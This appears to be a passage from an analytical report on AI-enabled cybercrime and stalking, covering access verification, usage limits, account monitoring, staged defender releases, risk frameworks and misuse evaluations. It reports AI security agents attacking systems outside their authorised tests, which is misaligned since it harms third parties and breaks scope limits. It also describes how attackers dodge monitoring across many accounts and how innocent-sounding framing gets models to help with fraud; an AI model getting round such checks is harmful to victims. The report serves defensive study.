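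That happened while very few organisations had access. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), about 40 were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its own programme. If one approval in 1,000 gave an attacker access, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 4% with 40 approvals and 95% with 3,000. This comparison understates the smaller scheme's risk, because one organisation can have many users. It also leaves out the thousands of defenders whom the smaller scheme would exclude.

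Both companies have since made approved accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. Under such a rule, the French-speaking activist who used stolen keys for a month would have needed new ones every week. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key. By default, its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved networks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

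An honest customer can still harm a stranger if the model attacks something outside the authorised test. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face this way in July. In a test based on that incident, GPT-6 Cyber attacked forbidden systems in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous security model. Both rates are from before OpenAI added any safety instructions.

These checks delay legitimate users and interrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. One of them, Helton, describes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude unexpectedly blocked him and how approval came a few days after he applied. A wait of a few days is tolerable for planned research but not during a break-in. Reviews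 for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and Anthropic says that approved users may still be wrongly blocked. Neither company's terms give figures for how many honest applicants it has rejected or how many impostors it has approved.

### Limits on use

Usage limits hinder an attacker more when the attack needs the model more often. The Chinese dating-app studio had Claude write roughly 169,000 messages a day. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day per account, it would have needed about 169 accounts. Opening that many would be a nuisance if each required a different person's passport but would hardly matter if an email address were enough, so usage limits depend on identity checks.

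A stalker who wants one convincing message will never reach a usage limit. An intruder who needs the model's help with every attempt to break into one company might, and cutting 200 attempts to 20 can greatly reduce the intruder's overall chance of success. But the limit doesn't affect attempts the intruder makes without the model.

Strict usage limits would also restrict some of the people developers most want to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month. Few criminals can use that much, so a developer can't treat heavy use as a sign of crime.

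Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people can use an organisation's access, but not what each of them does. An organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit, so one administrator's mistake could stop a whole team's work.

### What a whole account reveals

A user might ask a chatbot where a particular woman works, who her friends are, which gym she goes to and how a stranger could strike up a conversation with her. A filter that checks each request separately would flag none of them, but someone who looks at the whole account can see sustained interest in one person.

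Suppose that one user in 100,000 means to harm somebody in particular, and that each question about the same private person is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anybody else. Every question then doubles the odds. After ten, the probability that the user is dangerous is still only about 1%, so 99 of every 100 people flagged at that point would be innocent. After twenty, the odds are

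2²⁰ : 99,999 ≈ 10.5 : 1

which is a probability of about 91%.

The doubling assumes that each question is independent evidence. But someone with an innocent reason to ask ten questions, such as a biographer or a woman checking whether her violent ex-husband has moved nearby, will probably ask ten more. Software can pick out accounts with many such questions, but a person has to read them before anybody acts. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default in its verification scheme.

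Mass misuse shows up as repetition, such as 44 AI agents writing reports on many organisations in the same format. An attacker can keep each account's volume low by opening more accounts, but the accounts may still share a payment card, a network address or a set of instructions. The developer has to compare accounts to find these links, whereas it may be able to identify a stalker from a single account.

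Counting suspicious techniques works less well for identifying the most dangerous accounts. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, the median user turned to Claude for 16 hacking techniques. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, even though it had the maximum risk score of 100. Unlike those accounts, it had Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human help. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions, and to detect when the model decides where to go next inside a network.

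This monitoring requires the developer to keep what users write. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its scheme, with an exemption for some organisations. A security team's stored data may describe unpatched flaws in its employer's systems, which would be valuable to a thief. The monitoring also misses anything an attacker does with another company's model or a private copy of an open-weight one.

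### Bans and warnings between companies

The sooner a ban comes, the more it hurts an opportunist. If an attack brings in 13.6 cents for each person reached, each message costs 3 cents and a replacement account costs $50, the attacker breaks even when an account lasts for about 470 messages. An account that lasts for 10,000 messages adds half a cent to the cost of each, so the attack is still profitable, but one that lasts for only 100 adds 50 cents, and the attacker loses money.

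A spy with one important target would barely notice the $50. The ban may be an obstacle for an abusive ex-partner if no other model will do what he wants, but it does not make him lose interest in the woman. It may even leave her worse off if the developer has no other way to see what he is planning. Investigators who find a targeted attacker therefore have some reason to identify the victim before closing the account, provided the delay doesn't help the attacker.

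The wrong person can also lose an account, for example when a thief has used the owner's access key. If the owner is a small software company whose product runs on the model, a ban cuts off its customers too.

Banned users can go to another developer, so companies have reason to warn one another. Suppose an attacker uses four companies' models in turn, and each company takes a week to notice the misuse. Without shared warnings, the attacker gets four weeks, but a good enough warning from the first company could reduce that to little more than one. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic regularly gives government and industry partners descriptions of attackers' methods and technical indicators, such as signs of an attacker's software.

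These warnings probably work best against opportunists, who reuse the same tools on many victims. The Russian group rewrote its malware whenever security products recognised it, so a list of old indicators would quickly have become useless. Against a group like that, it would be more useful to share its targets, which change less often than its tools. But if a list of targets leaked, it would tell other attackers whom to pursue. If companies shared the names of suspected users, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model.

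### Should monitoring be secret?

LoJack's hidden trackers deterred car thieves generally, and some AI monitoring is also hidden. Users know from the developers' terms that they may be monitored, but they don't know what attracts attention. If a developer secretly reviewed 3% of accounts at random, an operation with 169 accounts would have about a 99% chance of having at least one reviewed, which might expose the rest. A stalker with one account would have a 3% chance of being reviewed.

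There are two reasons to expect secret monitoring to deter AI misuse less than trackers deter car theft. A car thief who is caught may go to prison, while most people who misuse a model risk losing only an account. Attackers can also tell which models a developer is able to monitor, so secret monitoring of commercial models may push some attackers towards open-weight ones, much as some car thefts in Mexico moved to states without trackers. As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured how much monitoring deters AI misuse or shifts it to other models.

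Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. A researcher who doesn't know what activity triggered a ban can't explain that activity, and outsiders can't check whether the system flags some nationalities or professions more often than others. Anthropic's terms let it withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

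Deterrence does not require this much secrecy. LoJack was publicly known, but thieves could not tell which cars had it. A developer could likewise publish what it monitors for, how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal, while keeping its exact thresholds secret. Anthropic describes the steps its investigators follow, from detection to bans to sharing what they learned, but gives no error rate for any of them.

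### Letting defenders go first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to selected defenders first, so they can fix their software before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period "a defender's window".

Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. It estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. In August, Anthropic began offering the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert cannot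 steer the model towards an attack. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so it still matters whose code the customer is scanning. The verification scheme's October tiers then opened direct access to more people. Riley reports that Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to defenders first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early users found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws in those projects that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

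Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, so the final share should be higher. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model.

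One round of searching for flaws doesn't make a program safe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, but GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity. Some of those 81 may have been in newer code.

The window can also be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. By early August, OpenAI had delayed a model, Astra, because it had reached what OpenAI classes as critical hacking ability. A spy may also know of a flaw already that the early users have missed.

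Much of the harm from restricting access falls on defenders outside the chosen group. At first, Glasswing's members could not tell anyone else what they had found, though Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed this rule within weeks. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects everyone who uses the software, but withholding defensive tools and lessons mainly hurts other defenders.

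### Removing easy victims

A security update protects only those who install it. Many of the flaws that attackers try almost every day are years old, and an organisation that never installs updates gains nothing when a model finds a new one. Attackers can also study an update to find the flaw it fixes, which makes late installers easier to attack. Anthropic advises software makers to release updates faster and network owners to spend less time testing them before installation. It also recommends a second login step, such as a code from a phone, which would have protected many of the FortiGate intruder's victims.

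If only one company updates its software, an opportunist may just attack another that hasn't. If the software maker installs the update for everyone, the attacker has to find another weakness or give up. The maker is therefore better placed than any of its customers to reduce opportunistic crime.

Updates help less against a targeted attacker, who has a reason to look for another way in. They are still worthwhile as one more defence, but the intended victim also needs other help.

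| Who can act | Against an opportunist | Against a targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Install updates automatically, allow no default passwords | Alert a user whose account somebody keeps trying to enter |
| Employer | Require a second login step | Check callers' identities, keep staff addresses private |
| Bank | Delay unusual payments | Call the customer on a number it already has |
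| AI developer | Link accounts that repeat the same misuse | Preserve evidence, warn the person through a safe channel |
| Police and victim services | Take down shared criminal infrastructure | Enforce protective orders, help the victim plan for safety |

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect a fraud at its last step and stop a $1.5 million payment. The attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain the transfer.

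### Helping people an attacker has chosen

Money for early access goes mainly to large institutions and widely shared software. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Some of these institutions, like NATO, are obvious targets for spies. A local activist or a woman with a violent ex-husband may be just as certain to be targeted, but neither runs critical infrastructure or has a security team that could be trained.

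The intended victim of a targeted attack may not know that anyone is targeting her. The AI developer may have her name from the attacker's requests, but often can't contact her safely or be sure that the threat is real. Anthropic's outline of its investigations mentions sharing findings with governments, security partners and the public when relevant, but has no separate step for warning an intended victim. An email provider is often better placed to warn her, because it already has a relationship with her and can see attempts to get into her account.

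A badly delivered warning can make things worse. A man who reads his wife's messages will also read a warning sent to her phone. If she then changes every password at once, he will know she has found out, and he may become violent. A domestic violence advocate can help her find a phone he can't get into, save evidence and decide which accounts to secure first. The advocate needs contacts at the phone company and the email provider, because he may be the legal owner of the account she is trying to protect.

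## How risk frameworks and tests represent the attacker

AI developers decide which protections to build partly by describing the attackers they expect and testing how much a model would help them. Many of these descriptions rank attackers by skill and money. This ranking is useful for some purposes, but it can put a spammer and a stalker in the same category even though different measures stop them.

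### What the frameworks sort by

Several frameworks borrow a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on how to stop people stealing a model's parameters. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

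| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal group |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
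| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

RAND deliberately merged attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single scale. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, so a company can choose a level to withstand and plan its security accordingly.

The scale treats the choice of victim as part of capacity. OC1 includes experienced hackers who make completely untargeted attacks. OC2, which RAND calls "professional opportunistic efforts", includes capable groups when they attack indiscriminately or give a target low priority. The levels describe operations rather than people, so a gang may be at OC2 while it tries stolen passwords on thousands of companies and at OC3 once it concentrates on one of them. Collins and colleagues made the same point when they described "opportunistic" and "targeted"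 as modes of attack.

This is sensible for a single company. An attacker who spreads $10,000 over 1,000 companies spends $10 on each, so each has to withstand only a $10 attack. The level is much less useful to a government that wants to know how many of the 1,000 will lose data, because the government also needs to know how many companies the attacker can reach and how many are vulnerable.

RAND's scale fits abusive partners badly. An abusive husband with no technical ability would be at OC1 by skill and budget, but OC1 assumes an attacker with no existing access, and he may own the account for his wife's phone. He has more in common with an insider, such as a disgruntled employee, than with a hobbyist. RAND puts insiders at OC3 alongside criminal groups, because defending against them takes a comparable investment. RAND designed the scale for AI companies guarding their models, so the problem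 is in applying it to other victims.

Skill also matters less for some attacks than a five-step scale suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts on 44 ways of stealing an AI company's technical know-how. The experts thought several, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems, were feasible even at OC1, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. If a company stopped 95% of OC4 operations and one agency mounted 20 independent operations against it, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though presumably not all against one company.

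Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which deals with catastrophic risks, also grades attackers by ability and resources. Its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons covers well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. For AI that could automate research, it adds users backed by top-tier states. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

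Victim selection matters little for these weapons thresholds, because the attackers want mass casualties and may not care who the victims are. Knowing how many attempts such a group could make would be more useful. Where the policy uses the word "opportunistic", it refers to the theft of a model's parameters. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage rules, so this policy would not normally cover a stalker.

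OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around what models can do. It tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical, that could create new risks of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Starting from capability is practical because a developer can test its model but not the people who will use it. However, someone still has to work out how much harm a given capability would lead to.

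### From a capability to an expected loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cybercrime risk by estimating the damage, in dollars, that a type of attack does each year with and without AI. Murray and colleagues object that developers usually tie protections to capability thresholds without measuring risk, so nobody can say how much a protection reduces it.

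Murray and colleagues start by combining an actor, a target and a vector into a scenario. The actor is one of RAND's five levels. The target is a type of organisation, such as financially attractive companies or critical infrastructure. The vector is the sequence of events that leads to harm, for example breaking in through an internet-facing program, copying files and then locking them. Motive and the strength of the defences are not separate dimensions, because they infer motive from the actor and vector, and defences from the target. The scenario specifies the type of victim but not how the attacker picks a particular one.

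There are far too many combinations to model, so they kept nine. They favoured attacks that were common and realistic, and included only those where they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. Their results therefore can't show what share of all cybercrime is made worse by AI.

For each scenario, the expected damage per year is

R = A × n × p × D

where A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 groups make 50 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups and the number of attempts by 20% each, the success rate from 2% to 3% and the damage by 10%, the total becomes about $47.5 million. It has more than doubled, although no factor has risen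 by more than half.

To estimate p, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques. The attacker has to complete every step in the scenario, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the attack has a 33% chance of success, and raising each step to 90% increases that to 59%. The method treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure, but a real intruder might get in and leave traces that make a later step harder.

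Estimators next use past cases, security reports and expert review to estimate each number in a world without useful AI. They then judge how the numbers would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. One setting represents the best AI of October 2025, when the top results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this setting no longer describes current AI. The other setting represents a model that can solve every task on both benchmarks. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the estimators' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

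Murray and colleagues struggled to get estimates, and only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage.

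With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. Claude attributed these falls to AI tools hindering or misleading skilled attackers. But Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, and narrower ranges cut off the very high values that pull up an average. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

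Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The rationale Claude generated was that more attempts would need more infrastructure and attract the police. The size of the FortiGate campaign in early 2026 is a reason to doubt this.

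The model also leaves out defenders' responses and assumes attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would work for an attacker who needs access once, but a single factor can't represent both the scammer who needs one email template and the dating-app studio that needed millions of messages.

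A single total in dollars also doesn't show which kind of attacker is responsible. Suppose one attacker makes 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of doing $1,000 of damage, and another makes one attempt a year with a 10% chance of doing $100,000. Each causes an expected $10,000 of damage a year. A usage limit that halves the number of attempts would halve the first attacker's total but might not affect the second's. The four factors are therefore more informative here than their product. Dollars are also a poor measure of the harm a stalker does, and none of the nine scenarios includes a stalker.

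### Do better-defended targets come within reach?

Murray and colleagues modelled two pairs of scenarios in which the attacker's level stays the same but the target's size changes. In one pair, criminals attack small and large firms with ransomware, and in the other, state groups sabotage small and large infrastructure. If AI lowers the barrier to attacking bigger, better-protected organisations, attacks on the larger target in each pair should increase, which matters to anyone who relies on being hard to attack.

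They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The estimated number of attackers going after small firms rose with AI, as did successful attacks on them, while the figures for large firms rose only modestly. This result is plausible for opportunists, since a criminal who can rob more small firms with the same effort has little reason to take on a difficult one. However, human experts estimated only the small-firm scenario. If the comparison is between their figures and Claude's for large firms, part of the difference may come from Claude's caution.

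In the infrastructure results, the number of groups attacking large facilities rose relative to the number attacking small ones, especially when AI went from the October 2025 level to solving every benchmark task. But successful attacks on large facilities increased less than successful attacks on small ones. More attackers may try a difficult target without many of them succeeding.

The method works least well for attacks that do not happen yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no unskilled hackers attack such plants today, the starting number is zero, and multiplying it does not give a useful forecast, so somebody has to guess how many would try. Defenders would want to anticipate when opportunists will start attacking targets that used to be out of reach, but the method offers little help with this.

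### What fourteen models told would-be fraudsters

Murray and colleagues asked how much AI would change an attack. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined what models give people who ask for help with a crime. It tested fourteen language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

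Each scenario had versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. The researchers wrote a sequence of twelve requests for each version, two for each stage of the crime: planning, research on targets, making false identities or documents, contact with the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. One set of requests stated the criminal purpose openly, while the other asked for the same information but gave an innocent reason. The researchers also tried some simple instructions intended to override a model's safeguards. Altogether they ran 1,674 conversations, which gave 20,088 answers.

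Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether the answer provided material ready to use in a crime, and the second measured whether it gave information beyond what a web search would find. A score of 1 meant a refusal or no answer. On the first scale, 4 meant material that a criminal could use immediately, and 6 meant a tool that could do the work almost unaided.

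Most answers were of little use. On usable material, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information, the shares were 67.5% and 7.5%.

Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers, about four times the overall rate. When the request sounded innocent, a small uncensored Llama model had the highest predicted average on this scale, at 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. The Llama model was much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the ranking reflects willingness to help more than ability.

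Giving an innocent reason raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information. It made the most difference for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Models almost always refused these requests when the purpose was openly criminal, with an average score of 1.17 for usable material. That average rose to 1.89 when the same requests looked like legitimate security research. The simple override instructions had no detectable effect, though Mai and colleagues expect more sophisticated ones to have an effect.

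The models answered all three types of criminal similarly. In the statistical analysis, the gap between the most and least helpful models was about 14 times the gap between actor types. Similar answers are not necessarily equally valuable to each type, however, because an organised group can correct a flawed plan that a beginner could not.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models offered fairly little help unless someone put a lot of effort into getting round the safeguards. That conclusion applies to the average answer from models from 2025 or earlier, but someone preparing a scam needs only a few good answers. If each answer independently had a 5.6% chance of being ready to use, about half of all twelve-answer conversations would contain at least one usable answer. At the uncensored models' rate of 22.5%, about 95% would. The true shares are probably lower, because usable answers are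 likely to cluster in the same conversations, but they would be a better measure of a scammer's chances than the average score.

The scores also omit much of what opportunists want from AI. A romance scammer may already know how to deceive people and need a way to write to 1,000 of them at once. The Chinese dating-app studio used Claude for that, and its messages would have looked ordinary individually. A test for this kind of misuse would have to measure how many victims a model can keep talking to, for how long and at what cost.

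These scenarios don't account for the victim of a targeted attack. The research stage can concern a named person or a group, but the grades describe the answer, not whether it would work on that target. A profile good enough for mass emails may be useless to a man who wants to find where his former wife lives.

The table shows how the two frameworks and the two studies describe attackers.

| | Skill | Resources | Motive | Choice of victim |
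|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Yes | People, time, money and access | Only in examples | Untargeted attacks appear at the two lowest levels |
| Anthropic's thresholds for weapons | Yes | Team and funding | Catastrophic harm | Not needed for a fixed goal |
| Murray and colleagues | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Inferred from actor and vector | Type of target only |
| Mai and colleagues | Technical or not | Alone or in a group | Fraud throughout | Varies by scenario, but not tested separately |

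### Why capability scores say little about risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticizes hacking benchmarks mainly because a model can be good at something that criminals have no use for. A risk assessment has to identify a danger, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the consequences. A benchmark identifies the danger and partly indicates how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It does not measure whether the tool costs less than what attackers already have, lets them attack more people at once, helps them avoid detection or can be used by beginners.

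Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example of research getting ahead of practice. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models can write fluent emails at almost no cost. A separate industry count fell sharply in March 2023, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back.

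The domain evidence is persuasive, but the totals are less so. A phisher who replaces a hired writer with a chatbot and sends the same number of emails saves money without changing the count. Better emails could also deceive more people without an increase in the number sent. The figures end in 2024, before the automated operations that developers have since reported.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also use Herley's argument about Nigerian scammers to question what researchers test. If an implausible email works because it puts off people who would never pay, then a study that rates emails by how convincing they are may give the wrong emails the highest scores. They suggest testing whether a model can write emails that attract the most profitable victims. That proposal was reasonable when people had to answer the replies, but now that a chatbot can, it would be better to measure what the whole operation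 earns per hour of human work.

Researchers put 100 realistic technical questions to three leading models of the time to show how much the conclusion can depend on the method. The questions concerned small tasks an intruder might need help with, such as fixing a script, and mentioned no criminal purpose. The models answered at least 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 were right a little over half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third of the time. When the researchers stated the malicious intent, the models still complied in 64% to 81% of cases.

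Despite the 90% figure, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques but still required technical knowledge and did not let anybody attack many more victims. Their reasoning holds up better than the rating, because they warned that more accurate models or automated attacks would change the assessment, and by early 2026 the FortiGate intruder was using AI to attack hundreds of devices without much skill.

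Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. This is a good reason to keep running capability tests, but it doesn't justify calling the scores a measure of risk, and it gives little guidance on which defences to build first. For those purposes, they recommend adding costs and a comparison with what attackers can do without the model.

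### Measures for each attacker

An opportunist cares about what each victim costs. If building the tool costs F, the attacker makes N attempts at a cost of c each, and a share s of the attempts succeed, then

cost per victim = (F/N + c) / s

The 30 cents per click in Czybik and colleagues' phishing test is a cost per success (c/s) that counts a click as a success and leaves out the cost of the tool. A full measure would include that cost and follow the attack until the attacker gets paid.

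The share s should come from a realistic population. Suppose a model breaks into 90% of devices with a particular flaw, but only 1% of devices on the internet have it, so the attacker succeeds on 0.9% of attempts. A second model succeeds only half the time against a different flaw, but 10% of devices have that flaw, which gives a success rate of 5%. A benchmark made up entirely of vulnerable devices would rank the first model higher, even though the second succeeds more often across all devices.

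Throughput, the number of attempts an attacker can make in a day, also matters because a cheap attack may still be slow. At 10 cents an attempt and a 0.1% success rate, each victim costs $100. A fully automated system that makes 10,000 attempts a day would find ten victims daily. If a person has to spend two minutes approving each attempt, an eight-hour day allows only 240 attempts, which would find about one victim every four days. Tests should therefore record how much human time an attack still needs.

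These numbers matter little to a targeted attacker. For this kind of attacker, the useful measure is the chance of success against one defended target within a stated budget of money, time and tries. RAND's levels are well suited to setting that budget. For example, a tester could give one capable professional $10,000 and four weeks to reach a particular file in a simulated company, with and without the model, and repeat the exercise with many teams. The company should have staff who respond to alarms, because an attacker who plans 200 tries may be caught on the tenth.

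Testing models at a single time budget is not enough, because the model that does best in an hour may not do best in a month. If one model succeeds in 30% of trials after a day and 35% after a month, while another goes from 10% to 70%, the second is more dangerous to anyone targeted by a patient spy.

Developers already do something similar when they test their own safeguards, because the filter is a single defended target. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters. The aim was to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme, in preparation for state teams that might work on nothing else. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. This is a good test of how the filter stands up to a persistent attacker, but it is less informative about an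 opportunist, who may switch to another company's model.

A test of how much a model helps abusive partners would have to start from what such a person already knows. Researchers could give testers a volunteer's old address, habits and friends' names, and measure how often the model helps them find the volunteer's new address. The model's score on technical hacking tests would be nearly irrelevant to this risk.

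The most important question about an attacker who wants mass casualties is whether AI enables them to finish a long, difficult project. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Watching people do the work provides much better evidence than exam scores, but a trial of this size can miss important effects. If 5% of people could finish unaided and AI doubled that to 10%, a comparison of two groups of about 76 would usually fail to detect the increase. Models have also improved since then, and people with some training might benefit more than novices.

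### When one average ranks two models wrongly

Developers and governments often want a single score for each model. In the invented example below, testers try two models against 100 simulated organisations, half weakly defended and half well defended. The last row shows the results reweighted for a more realistic population in which 95% of organisations are weakly defended.

| Success rate | Model A | Model B |
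|---|---|---|
| Against weakly defended organisations | 60% | 40% |
| Against well-defended organisations | 0% | 30% |
| Average over the test | 30% | 35% |
| Average over a realistic population | 57% | 39.5% |

Model A is more dangerous than model B in the hands of an opportunist, who would break into about 570 of 1,000 real organisations with A and 395 with B, assuming equal costs. By the test average, however, B looks slightly more dangerous.

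Reweighting the test to match the real population corrects this but creates the opposite error. Model A now looks far more dangerous than Model B, although a spy who wants one well-defended ministry would fail with A and have a 30% chance of success with B. No choice of weights ranks the models correctly for both attackers, because a different model is more useful to each, so testers have to report the two results separately.

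An average success rate can also hide the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose two models each succeed in 10% of first attempts. One has an independent 10% chance on every try against any target. The other always beats a tenth of the targets and never beats the rest. An opportunist who attacks each target once would get the same number of victims from either model, on average. After 20 tries at the same target, the first model would have succeeded at least once about 88% of the time, and the second 10%. Testers can tell these models apart only by attacking the same target repeatedly.
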